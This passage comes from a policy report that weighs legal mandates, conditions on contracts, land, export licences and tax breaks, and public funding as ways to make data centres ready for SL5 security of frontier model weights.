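Under paragraph 5, this landlord would probably register the site as closed. Developers could then no longer take over a finished, unshielded hall for frontier work. They would have to sign a lease before the design was fixed or build for themselves, and either way the company that benefits from readiness would make the decision. The drawback is that a developer in a hurry would have fewer buildings to choose from. A tenant would also need its landlord's help to rehearse the plan, because the landlord may employ the guards and control the power supply. Either the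 lease or the law would have to guarantee that help.

### Security duties in Europe, Britain and the states

The main AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois impose no such duty. The three state laws rely mostly on companies' own frameworks, and the British bill on data centres was written with ordinary services in mind.

| Law | Security duty | Enforcer | Largest ordinary fine | Missing for SL5 readiness |
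|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Any named feature, or a duty on landlords |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | A minimum level of security |
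| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | A minimum level of security |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Proportionate measures against risks to the data centre's systems | DSIT and the communications regulator, Ofcom | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Protection of weights against top-priority state operations |

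The EU's duty is the broadest of the four. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The duty expressly includes physical infrastructure. The Commission can demand documents from developers, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine them.

"Adequate" could mean SL5 for a sufficiently dangerous model. The EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, gives a better idea of what it means today. A signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers it expects. A company that expects attacks by leading states must therefore plan for them, but it has considerable discretion over what it expects. The explicit minimum is closer to SL3 than SL5. The duty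 also falls on the developer, so a landlord could build an unshielded hall without breaking Article 55.

California was the first US state to introduce a legal requirement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must say how the company secures unreleased weights, and the company has to follow it, so the law gives some force to promises that were once voluntary. But it doesn't require the promises to be ambitious, so a company that promised SL2 and delivered it would comply with this part of the law.

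New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach and adds an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois went further with SB 315, which from 2028 requires annual independent audits of whether developers comply with their safeguards. Such an audit would expose a company that had promised a shielded hall and not built it, but would pass a company that had never promised one.

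The British bill comes closest to regulating the building itself. As introduced in November 2025, it covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts where a company runs the site only for itself, so it applies even to landlords who have never trained a model. It mainly aims to keep services running and limit the damage from attacks. A data centre could meet that aim with spare generators and good network security while its machines still leaked radio signals. The bill lets ministers order an operator to act on national security grounds, but such an order would probably come after a threat had become clear, when complying would mean a retrofit. To turn this framework into a readiness mandate, the government would need to write construction standards for sites that may hold frontier models, and it already has the list of companies to send them to.

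### The FRONTIER Act and powers in Washington

The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It sorts developers whose models used more than 10²⁶ operations into three tiers. "Large" developers have had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, counting affiliates. The thresholds for "very large" developers are $5 billion and $10 billion.

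The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes cybersecurity to stop anyone from altering or copying unpublished weights. They must also report stolen weights within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a new violation.

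So far the bill resembles California's law, but it also requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. These requirements must cover the security of weights, so an ambitious official might try to require SL5 readiness. That would probably be challenged in court, because the requirements apply to frameworks, which are documents, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) calls the rule-making power "narrow". The bill would still not cover data-centre landlords.

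Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That risk can arise from storing a model as well as from using it, so a verifier could reasonably consider what would happen if a state stole the weights. But the harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. A state that quietly used a stolen model to catch up in military research might never cause such an incident, even though this is one of the main losses that SL5 should prevent.

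The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could make the suspension depend on whether the developer had taken specified security measures. A developer that ignored an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day. But a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and nobody could shield a large data centre in that time. A company might prepare for such orders in advance, but only if it thought the government would stop its best model.

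Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but has a similar complaint. On the day the bill was introduced, Fathom (2026) asked for more tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan has since moved in that direction with changes she outlined on 19 November, which would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast. If "inadequate" could include a building that will not be ready in time, the revised bill would be closer to a readiness mandate than the July text.

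The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors in mid-November. At the start of December, Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. One dispute is over state laws. The July version would stop states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, while Trahan now wants to override only the weaker state laws. LawAI, a legal research group, had argued that an earlier draft overrode too much state law and gave federal officials too little authority. Neither version obviously prevents a state from requiring radio shielding in its building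 code, which is not one of the three listed subjects, but a developer might well sue.

The AI Kill Switch Act is closer in form to a readiness mandate, although it doesn't address theft. It would separate readiness from activation in the same way, since companies would have to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and the Department of Homeland Security would order a shutdown if needed. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. The bill shows that members of both parties will sponsor a duty to maintain a capability that may never be used. However, a shutdown capability is probably much cheaper than a shielded building, so the same members may not support requiring one.

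The Commerce Department can also act without a new law. A 2019 executive order lets it ban or restrict deals in information technology when the supplier is under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, and the deal poses an unacceptable risk. The department used this power in 2024 to ban the sale of Kaspersky's antivirus software, and then for the rule on cars.

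The department could use it to keep suspect network, control or power equipment out of AI data centres, if the equipment counts as information technology. This would help with one long-lead item, the supply chain, and would bind both landlords and developers. It could not make anyone build a shield, and it would not replace the supplier checks in the draft SL5 standard, which must also detect tampering with parts from friendly countries.

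### Rules that age, paperwork and incumbents

Opponents of detailed regulation say that AI changes too fast for it. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, partly agrees. He says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and that the FRONTIER Act avoids this by licensing competing verifiers who can improve their methods. Fathom developed this model and campaigns for it, so it is not neutral, but the answer is reasonable for tests of AI models. It helps less with buildings, because a hall built to a 2027 standard will keep the same walls for decades, however quickly verifiers update their methods.

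Building codes deal with changing standards by holding each building to the version in force when the owner applied for a permit. Shielding also ages more slowly than software, because the physics of radio waves does not change. The greater danger is that the design of AI systems will change in ways that make the data hall itself less useful, for example if developers learn to train their best models across many small sites.

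The complaint about paperwork applies more strongly to existing laws. They require companies to write frameworks and then follow them, so the safest framework to publish is a modest one. The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid this by having verifiers judge whether the safeguards are good enough, at least for the largest developers. Compliance with a readiness mandate for buildings is easier to check, because an inspector can put a transmitter on one side of a wall and a receiver on the other, though the rehearsed plan in the sample duty would be much easier to fake.

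One objection to a legal requirement is that large companies favour rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, and Rebecca Kern, a correspondent at The Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that industry would resist a similar federal law less because of that involvement. The companies may simply know what is workable, but they may also have steered lawmakers towards duties they were already meeting, which would explain why none of these laws requires new physical defences.

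Supporters reply that the laws leave small companies alone. Obernolte says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that his bill focuses on the largest developers and the most advanced models. Belfield argues that any company that can afford a frontier training run can also afford to comply with the regulation, which costs a small fraction as much. This argument is fairly convincing if compliance adds 1% to the cost of a one-gigawatt site, but less so for a newcomer with a 100-megawatt site, where it might add 9%.

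Exempting existing sites could favour incumbents more than the cost of shielding does. A company with several gigawatts of unshielded halls could go on using them, while a newcomer would have to build to the new standard. The duty to install better chips at the next replacement would narrow this advantage. To remove it, lawmakers would have to set a date after which nobody may keep frontier models in an unshielded hall. The companies with the most halls to convert would lobby for a later date.

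## The case for conditions on contracts, land, exports and tax breaks

A condition is a requirement that a company accepts in return for something it wants from the government. An agency that controls land or contracts can often set conditions under its existing powers, whereas a general duty to build the same security features would need a new law. The company's freedom to refuse gives it less reason to sue, but also limits how much the agency can ask for.

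The strongest argument for conditions is that AI companies currently need a lot from governments, including land, electricity, building permits and licences to ship chips abroad. They need most of these while the data centre is still being designed, when shielding is cheap to add. Martin Siegel, an energy lawyer, said in Bloomberg Government's *States Move Cautiously to Rein in Booming Data Center Buildout* (2026) that attaching conditions to assistance and tax relief is "what government does all the time". He thinks such rules are generally more likely than mandates to survive a legal challenge.

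### What the offer has to be worth

Let *B* be the profit a company expects from the government's offer, beyond what it could get elsewhere without the condition. The company accepts a readiness condition if

B + q × S > k

In the running example, readiness costs $400 million and saves the company $300 million on average, so the offer must be worth more than $100 million. For a company that would carry on without protection, the offer must be worth more than the full $400 million.

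| Offer | Assumption | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| A $200 million defence contract | 20% profit | $40 million |
| A permit one week sooner | One-gigawatt site that loses $1.8 billion from a three-month delay | About $140 million |
| No sales tax on computing hardware | 6% tax on $30 billion of hardware | $1.8 billion |

The margin and the tax rate are assumptions, while the cost of delay and the price of the hardware come from the estimates by Phillips-Robins and colleagues and by Epoch AI. A company would need three such contracts, or a single week saved on the permit, to make a net gain. Arjun Ramadevanahalli, a partner at the law firm Morgan Lewis, told Bloomberg Government that getting power quickly has been the priority for data-centre developers. An agency that can save them time therefore has more to bargain with than one that only buys their services.

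The government may still end up paying for the shielding. If every bidder for a contract needs a shielded hall, all of them will raise their prices, and the condition will work like a hidden subsidy.

### Security terms in defence contracts

Congress has already told the Pentagon to set security conditions for AI suppliers. Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the annual US defence policy law, took effect on 18 December 2025. It requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI systems the department acquires (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must cover insiders, suppliers, tampering and theft.

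Any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon will have to follow the framework as a condition of its contract. The strictest tier, for the most capable systems, must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", a category that includes classified military and intelligence networks. Agencies often shield such systems against radio leaks, so an official who wanted shielded data halls could argue that the law already supports them, which would be harder to argue under any of the state AI laws.

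The Pentagon would check compliance largely through schemes it already runs. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, an article on Section 1513, the framework will enter the defence contracting rules and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's security scheme for contractors. The section contains no penalty of its own, so the usual remedies would apply. A company that broke the terms could lose the contract or future work, and could face a fraud claim if it had lied about complying.

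The section gives the Pentagon wide discretion to set weaker security requirements. It required a progress report within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, but set no deadline for the framework. The Secretary must weigh the benefits of security against the harm of slowing AI development, and must tailor the requirements narrowly to the technology each company handles.

The law also covers only AI that the Pentagon acquires. If a developer sells the Pentagon a model, the law covers that model's weights and source code, perhaps including the copies at the site where the developer trained it. It does not cover an unreleased model that the developer uses only for its own research, although protecting such models is the top priority of the draft SL5 standard. A landlord that leases a hall to a cloud company has no agreement with the Pentagon, so the law does not cover it either.

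Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, a bill on reporting, on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill would cover companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. To be covered, a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did.

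These companies would have to report how they vet staff, control access, check suppliers and prevent theft of model weights. They would send the information with every bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk, and the Secretary would then have seven days to inform the congressional armed services committees.

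The bill sets no minimum level of security, so a company could truthfully report that its data centres have no shielding and still win the contract. The reports would still let officials compare bidders in a way that outsiders cannot today, and an official who cared about SL5 could prefer the better-prepared company. The 90-day cycle suits staff vetting and access rules, which change often. A single report on the building before its design is final would be more useful than many reports afterwards.

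Under S. 5601 and several other proposals, companies would be asked for information but would choose their own level of protection. Gillibrand's earlier bill, from June 2026, would have given contractors three days to report security breaches such as stolen weights and seven days to report worrying behaviour by a model (Defense One, 2026). The bill's text, published by GovInfo, expressly covered hosting contracts, so it could have applied to cloud companies. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), from a House Republican, proposed guidance on insider threats that contractors would not have to follow. In October, Banks wrote to the Pentagon asking it to find out what protections the developers have and where the gaps are, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. Of these measures, only Section 1513 could require a company to build anything.

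Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has asked the Trump administration to review frontier models before release and make passing the review a condition of government contracts, CNA reported on 11 May 2026. The requirement would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models by voluntary agreement, would lead the work on the requirements, and a new office in the Commerce Department would enforce them.

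The proposed review would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons. It would not cover the security of the data centre, but the government could apply the same pass-or-fail rule there. The Pentagon is unlikely to give up frontier AI altogether, so a threat to withhold contracts would be credible only if at least one good supplier passed. Once one company had passed, its rivals would lose business until they did too, and competition, which does not usually encourage companies to spend on security, would begin to do so.

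### How the Pentagon moved from promises to certificates

The Pentagon has set security conditions for its suppliers since 2013. A contract clause gave contractors that handled sensitive but unclassified information until the end of 2017 to meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. The Pentagon relied on self-attestation, in which companies declare their own compliance, with no outside check.

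In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that contractors were not applying the requirements consistently. Some had not enforced strong passwords or multi-factor authentication, basic measures that cost little compared with a shielded building. In January 2020 the Pentagon published the first version of CMMC, which had five levels and used outside assessors. From November 2020 it also required contractors to calculate a security score, from −203 to 110, and submit it to a government database.

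A company's self-assessment can be far from the truth. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142, but the company did not correct its entry until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that lies to get paid. The Act gives contract conditions a force that voluntary public promises lack, but the government can use it only after someone discovers the lie.

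After complaints about cost, the Pentagon cut CMMC to three levels in November 2021 and let more companies assess themselves. It issued the final programme rule in October 2024, and the rule that puts CMMC into contracts took effect on 10 November 2025. The first year relied mainly on self-assessment. Under the rule, many contracts at the middle level would normally require outside certification from 10 November 2026, and the programme would apply in full from November 2028.

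Routine outside certification is therefore planned to start nearly nine years after the original compliance deadline. At the same pace, an SL5 condition that began in 2027 would have regular inspections in about 2036. It could move faster, because CMMC has to cover tens of thousands of suppliers, many of them small, while an SL5 scheme might cover a few dozen very large sites. But CMMC shows that an agency should have its inspectors ready before it signs the contracts, particularly when they need to check what is inside the walls.

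Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security*, a law firm's commentary on the 2026 act, says that some companies accepted the earlier terms without doing the work needed to comply, and predicts something similar with AI. It also says that companies that invested early gained a competitive advantage. That advantage depends on the Pentagon turning away bidders who do not comply. A CMMC certificate doesn't show SL5 readiness, since the scheme protects unclassified information and doesn't require radio shielding.

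### Leases on federal land

Land leases are a good place for security conditions because the government and the builder negotiate them before the design of the walls is final. The lease also binds whoever builds the hall, even a property company that has not yet found a tenant. Military bases already have fences, guards and controlled ground, which may provide some of the outer protection that SL5 needs.

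President Biden's Executive Order 14141, of 14 January 2025, came close to a readiness condition. It required the Defense and Energy departments to identify at least three sites each for frontier AI data centres. Companies leasing the land would pay the full cost of building there and follow cyber, physical and supply-chain security standards meant to protect model weights as well as equipment. The departments would have written the detailed terms into each lease.

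President Trump replaced the order on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14318, which offers federal land and faster permits to speed up construction but sets no comparable standard for protecting weights. The Air Force then offered more than 3,000 acres on five bases, two-thirds of it at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to Breaking Defense.

The Air Force's terms cover other risks. Inside Defense's *Air Force planning to lease land at bases for commercial AI data centers* reported that tenants would pay at least fair market value for leases usually lasting no more than 50 years. They would have to limit the risk to the Air Force's missions and the surrounding community, and plan for reliable supplies of energy, water and communications. The Air Force could use a similar clause to require tenants to protect their data centres from spies.

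The Army wants computing power in return for its land. Nieberg (2026) reports in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers on at least 4 bases* that the Army has conditionally chosen the Carlyle Group, an investment firm, and CyrusOne, a data-centre operator, to build at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Army also plans to host data centres at two more bases.

Representative Cory Mills, a Republican, soon proposed a security condition for such deals. His clause in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would prohibit data centres on military bases from using Chinese-built components. Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026) describes it as the only rule on data centres to get into the committee's version of the bill. House Republicans (2026) announced in July that the House had passed the bill.

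The clause crudely addresses the supply chain, one of the slow items in SL5 readiness. It would exclude a harmless Chinese bracket but miss a part tampered with in a friendly country. According to Mother Jones, the Army called it an "unworkable standard" that would drive away over $1.3 billion in private capital. In Bloomberg Government's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026), a senior Army official said that American industry doesn't yet make some of the parts. At Epoch AI's typical price of $44 billion per gigawatt, $1.3 billion would pay for only about 30 megawatts, so the Army may have counted only the early stages of its projects.

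The White House Office of Management and Budget objected more mildly. Its *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), issued on 21 July, supports bringing supply chains back to the United States but warns that "immediate and broad restrictions" could discourage private investment on Army land. A clause that named the riskiest parts and gave suppliers time to make them might therefore meet less resistance.

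Shielding should be easier to require than American components because builders can already buy it. Suitable chips were not yet on sale in March 2026, so the lease could require them only when the tenant next replaces its equipment.

Someone also has to enforce the lease. *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Garamendi, 2026), proposed by Representative John Garamendi, a Democrat, would have required the Pentagon to certify several facts before agreeing to a data centre on its land, including whether it was considering a "kick out" clause. Such a clause would let it remove a data centre that posed an unacceptable risk to national security or military readiness. A House committee rejected the Democratic amendments on data centres (Picon and Davidson, 2026, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*).

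Even with such a clause, the Army would hesitate to evict a tenant that had spent $44 billion on the site and paid its rent in computing power, because the Army would lose that computing power too. As with a mandate, a threat to keep the chips switched off until the hall passes inspection is more credible. The lease could let the Army's engineers do the inspection.

### Export licences for chips and models

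American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a foreign data centre may need a US licence to import them. Its operator needs that licence more than any contract, because the site can't earn anything without the chips. The Commerce Department can attach security terms to the licence under existing law.

The department planned to do this on a large scale in the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which limited chip exports to most countries. A company could avoid many of these limits if the department approved it as a "validated end user", which meant accepting terms on physical, cyber and personnel security and reporting regularly on its chips. The cybersecurity terms drew on FedRAMP High, the strictest ordinary set of controls for cloud services used by US civilian agencies. An American company with worldwide approval also had to keep at least half of its AI computing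 power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies.

FedRAMP High falls well short of SL5, but a government that could make companies accept one standard in return for chips could later have asked for a stricter one. Companies never had to comply, because the department announced that it would withdraw the rule two days before the main requirements were due to apply on 15 May 2025.

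The Trump administration then turned to individual deals. In May 2025 it agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy large numbers of advanced chips, with what Mondaq (2026) calls strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of users. In November 2025 the department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, again with security and reporting conditions. The public descriptions are too general to show whether the terms cover shielding or the protection of model weights. A negotiated deal can fit a particular site better than a worldwide rule, but other builders cannot design their data halls to meet its terms if those terms are not published.

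A company that breaks export rules can face a civil fine of about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a wrongful shipment of $1 billion in chips could cost it $2 billion. The department can also cut the company off from future exports. The restrictions follow the chips after delivery, and Mondaq warns that a foreign operator that only houses a tenant's servers may be liable for restricted chips in its building. Export rules can therefore give landlords abroad a reason to care about security, which most American proposals don't do for landlords at home.

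Export licences do not normally apply to chips that stay in the United States, where many of the largest sites are, but they could still affect how those chips are designed. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips. A similar law could require better memory protection. Chip makers would probably include that protection in the chips they sell at home too, because designing two versions would cost more than designing one.

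The department can also restrict exports of the models. In June 2026 it imposed controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted the controls by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described a lawsuit and demands from members of both parties to know the legal basis. In principle, the department could let a developer serve foreign customers only if it secured its American data centres. This condition would be powerful for a company that depends on foreign sales, but the episode suggests that it would be challenged quickly. It would also weaken as the developer came to value its models more for its own research than for sale.

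### Faster permits and tax breaks

Pennsylvania offers a simple model for other states. In February 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro announced standards for data centres that want the state's full support. These data centres must bring their own electricity generation, engage with the local community, and train and hire local workers. In return, they get faster and more certain permits and access to the state's tax credits.

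The state could add SL5 readiness to the list. A developer would submit its shielding plans with its permit application. An independent laboratory would test the finished hall, since a state permit office is unlikely to have staff who can measure radio leaks. The state would grant the tax credit only after the hall had passed, so it wouldn't have to sue to recover money from a company that had built inadequate shielding. It could also reclaim the credit if a later inspection found that the operator had drilled through the shielding to add a pipe.

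A faster permit is harder to take back, so the state could approve the foundations quickly and make later approval of the power connection depend on the test. Applicants would need to know how long the normal queue is, because faster approval is worth little if the state approves everybody quickly.

Not every state could strike such a bargain. Justine Kasznica, a Pittsburgh lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that Pennsylvania attracts developers because of its cheap land and supplies of water and energy. A less attractive state that demanded shielding might lose the project. SL5 benefits the whole country, but the jobs and tax revenue go to whichever state gets the site, so each state has a reason to ask for less than its neighbour. Kasznica also expects restrictive bills to fail, and sees a risk of lawsuits if a state treats data centres worse than a comparable industry.

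Some states are becoming less generous with tax breaks for reasons other than security. In February 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois proposed a two-year pause on new tax credits for data centres because he was worried about affordability for families. A state without tax credits cannot attach security conditions to them, but it could add such conditions if it later restores the credits.

A condition on a federal tax break would avoid the competition between states. Since 2025, federal law has let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year instead of spreading it over about six tax years. For $30 billion of computing hardware, a tax rate of 21% and a discount rate of 10%, the earlier deduction is worth roughly $900 million to a company with enough taxable profit. Congress could pass a law reserving this deduction for sites that pass a readiness test. A company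 could still decline the test, but it would give up more than twice the $400 million cost of readiness.

### Companies that can do without the offer

A condition doesn't bind a company that doesn't want what the government is offering. According to The Vanguard USA, the Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it announced with eight companies in May 2026, after a dispute over limits on the military use of its Claude models. If one of the leading developers has no Pentagon contract, a contract condition does nothing to secure its data centres. S. 5601 would cover a contractor that builds on such a developer's model, but the contractor would have to do the reporting, and it may know little about the developer's data centres.

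A company with private land, a local power supply and domestic customers could avoid the land and export conditions too. It would still need permits and would probably want tax relief, so conditions on these would reach more companies than conditions on defence contracts. But states control most permits and tax breaks, and they have the least reason to pay for national security.

Companies can also separate their government work from their other work. On a one-gigawatt campus with ten equal halls, for example, one hall might serve the Pentagon. If costs are proportional to size, meeting the condition in that hall would cost $40 million, which the profit on a $200 million contract would just cover. The other nine halls would stay unshielded, and if the developer trained its best model there, the condition would not protect it. To get the whole campus shielded, the Pentagon would have to offer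 something worth ten times as much.

It could instead demand protection for every copy of any model it buys, wherever the company keeps it. Section 1513 might allow this, because its definition includes the weights and the other components used in development. A company would object that the requirement was not narrowly tailored. Courts can be sceptical of conditions that have little to do with the purchase. They blocked President Biden's 2021 order requiring federal contractors' staff to be vaccinated in much of the country, partly because they doubted that his power over procurement went that far. Model security is more closely connected to the purchase, because a thief who copies the weights from a commercial data centre has the same model that the armed forces use.

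Agencies may be the weakest part of the scheme, because they also want the deal. The Army wanted computing power and private investment, and it fought a security condition on its own land. The Commerce Department enforces export controls but also promotes American exports, and in December 2025 the administration approved sales of certain advanced chips to customers in China. An official whose success depends on signing agreements will find it easy to accept a weaker standard or a later deadline. Congress could reduce this problem by having a different body, such as an intelligence agency, set the standard and inspect the data halls.

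Policies on conditions have also changed quickly. Biden's land order lasted six months and the diffusion rule four, while an American data centre takes about two years to go from approval to running chips. A builder that expects the terms to disappear has a reason to delay signing. But a new president cannot easily rewrite a signed contract. If the Army had put a shielding requirement into its leases at Fort Bliss and Dugway, it could have enforced that requirement for decades, even after the policy behind it had ended.

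## The case for public funding and government-built facilities

Taxpayers pay for national defence because it protects everybody, including people who would not have bought it themselves. Supporters of public funding see SL5 the same way, and argue that the public should pay for it because the public gets most of the benefit. In the running example, readiness at one site saves society $2 billion on average but saves the company only $300 million.

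Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, add that the problem gets worse at higher security levels, because each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last. They think developers can reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from the national security agencies. A programme that started in late 2026 would therefore finish in late 2031 at the earliest, at least two years after the SL5 Task Force wants SL5 to be an option.

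Companies also can't buy everything they would need. Nevo notes that the US government has kept some of its anti-tamper technology from industry because it is sensitive. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign spies that companies don't, and they can test a company's defences with attacks that no commercial tester could copy. These are reasons for the government to share its technology, knowledge and testing, which it could do without paying for construction. The case for public funding depends on who benefits and whether companies would build the security features without it.

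### From a feasibility study to full-scale sites

Nevo's 2025 essay proposes a national "sprint" of two to three years, coordinated by the White House. Work on buildings would begin with a feasibility study by the Defense and Energy departments and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agencies would look for existing sites worth retrofitting, write detailed construction requirements, and work out who has the legal authority to build and run a secure data centre.

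The Defense or Energy Department would then fund or build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones from scratch. Engineers would use the sites to test individual parts of the SL5 design and to train staff, and government clients could run sensitive work there. The sites would also be used to secure a model in an emergency if it was found to be critical only after it was trained, though moving it would be too late if a spy had already copied the weights.

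Full-scale sites would come last. The government would own them and run them with industry, much as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. The Defense Department would handle physical security, intelligence agencies would handle counterintelligence, and only vetted people who were needed at the site could enter. Nevo expects this stage to cost tens of billions of dollars. At the typical price Epoch AI gives, $30 billion buys about 0.7 gigawatts of capacity, before the cost of any extra security. That could be enough to run an important model, but probably not to train the largest models of the 2030s.

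This order limits waste, since the government could stop after a cheap study or a disappointing pilot, but it is slow. At a site approved in late 2026, the walls will be up before any pilot produces results, so the programme would mainly help later sites unless the agencies published their construction requirements as soon as they had them.

Government sites could discourage companies from preparing their own. If a company could move its sensitive work into a government site for $500 million, preparing its own site would save it at most $500 million instead of $1.5 billion, and would be worth only $100 million to it on average. The government could avoid this by reserving its emergency space for companies that had prepared.

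### Research on chips, software and staff

The research Nevo wants funded is more useful to companies that build their own facilities. He proposes money to help chip manufacturers put the government's tamper protection and emission controls into ordinary designs. The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would also fund new protections against physical attack. He wants these protections to reach at least level 5 on the nine-level scale of technology readiness, which roughly means that a component works in realistic conditions. A chip maker would still have to turn the component into a product, but with less risk of finding out late that it doesn't work.

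The Commerce Department would map the supply chain in enough detail to show where someone could tamper with a shipment. Nevo suggests the government might also keep a reserve of critical components, as it does with oil.

His software programme has to cover companies whose code can run to billions of lines. The National Security Agency (NSA) would share its code-auditing techniques. DARPA would expand a project that translates programs from C into Rust, a language that rules out many common memory errors, and would make it easier for non-specialists to prove mathematically that a program does what it should. Most of this can be added after a data centre opens, so it is less urgent for readiness than the work on chips.

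Two federal security agencies would develop staff checks that are stricter than most employers' but don't slow hiring too much. These checks might require exceptions to employment law, and Nevo cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would also test strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them, using break-ins, deception and unpublished software flaws. Companies would have to fix the worst problems quickly.

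### How experts ranked partnerships

Gekker and colleagues tried to find out which AI security projects deserve priority. They used professional networks to invite 30 senior experts to initial interviews. They held five interviews, which helped them draw up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants added ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5.

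The researchers converted these marks to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to reflect the scoring guide's descriptions, and averaged them. Public-private partnerships for large investments in secure AI scored 38.5 and came sixth out of 68 projects. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first with 46.9.

The conversion gives a single top mark a lot of weight. The published average and spread for partnerships could have come from just six marks (two 5s, three 4s and a 3), since participants could skip projects. If those were the marks, partnerships would have ranked first if one expert had changed a 4 to a 5, and dropped out of the top ten if one had changed a 5 to a 4. Their sixth place is therefore weak evidence for preferring them to the projects ranked near them.

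Partnerships did worse on cost-effectiveness. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted how many organisations were already working on it. The formula was

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Partnerships scored 0.17, well outside the top ten, while government help with background checks scored 0.48. An online library of security guidance came first with 2.29, although its importance score was only 8.75. These results suggest that an agency with few staff could begin by helping with background checks. They don't show that partnerships are poor value for taxpayers, because "effort" here includes difficulty and coordination as well as money.

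The partnership chapter suggests letting developers use Energy Department facilities, which already protect nuclear material. Government hackers would test the developers' defences, and officials would pilot security rules before applying them generally. The chapter also recommends joint work on standards, convened by a neutral body such as RAND. Since reaching SL5 would take longer than a presidential term, it calls for bipartisan, multi-year funding and for independent audits, perhaps under a joint board of officials and companies.

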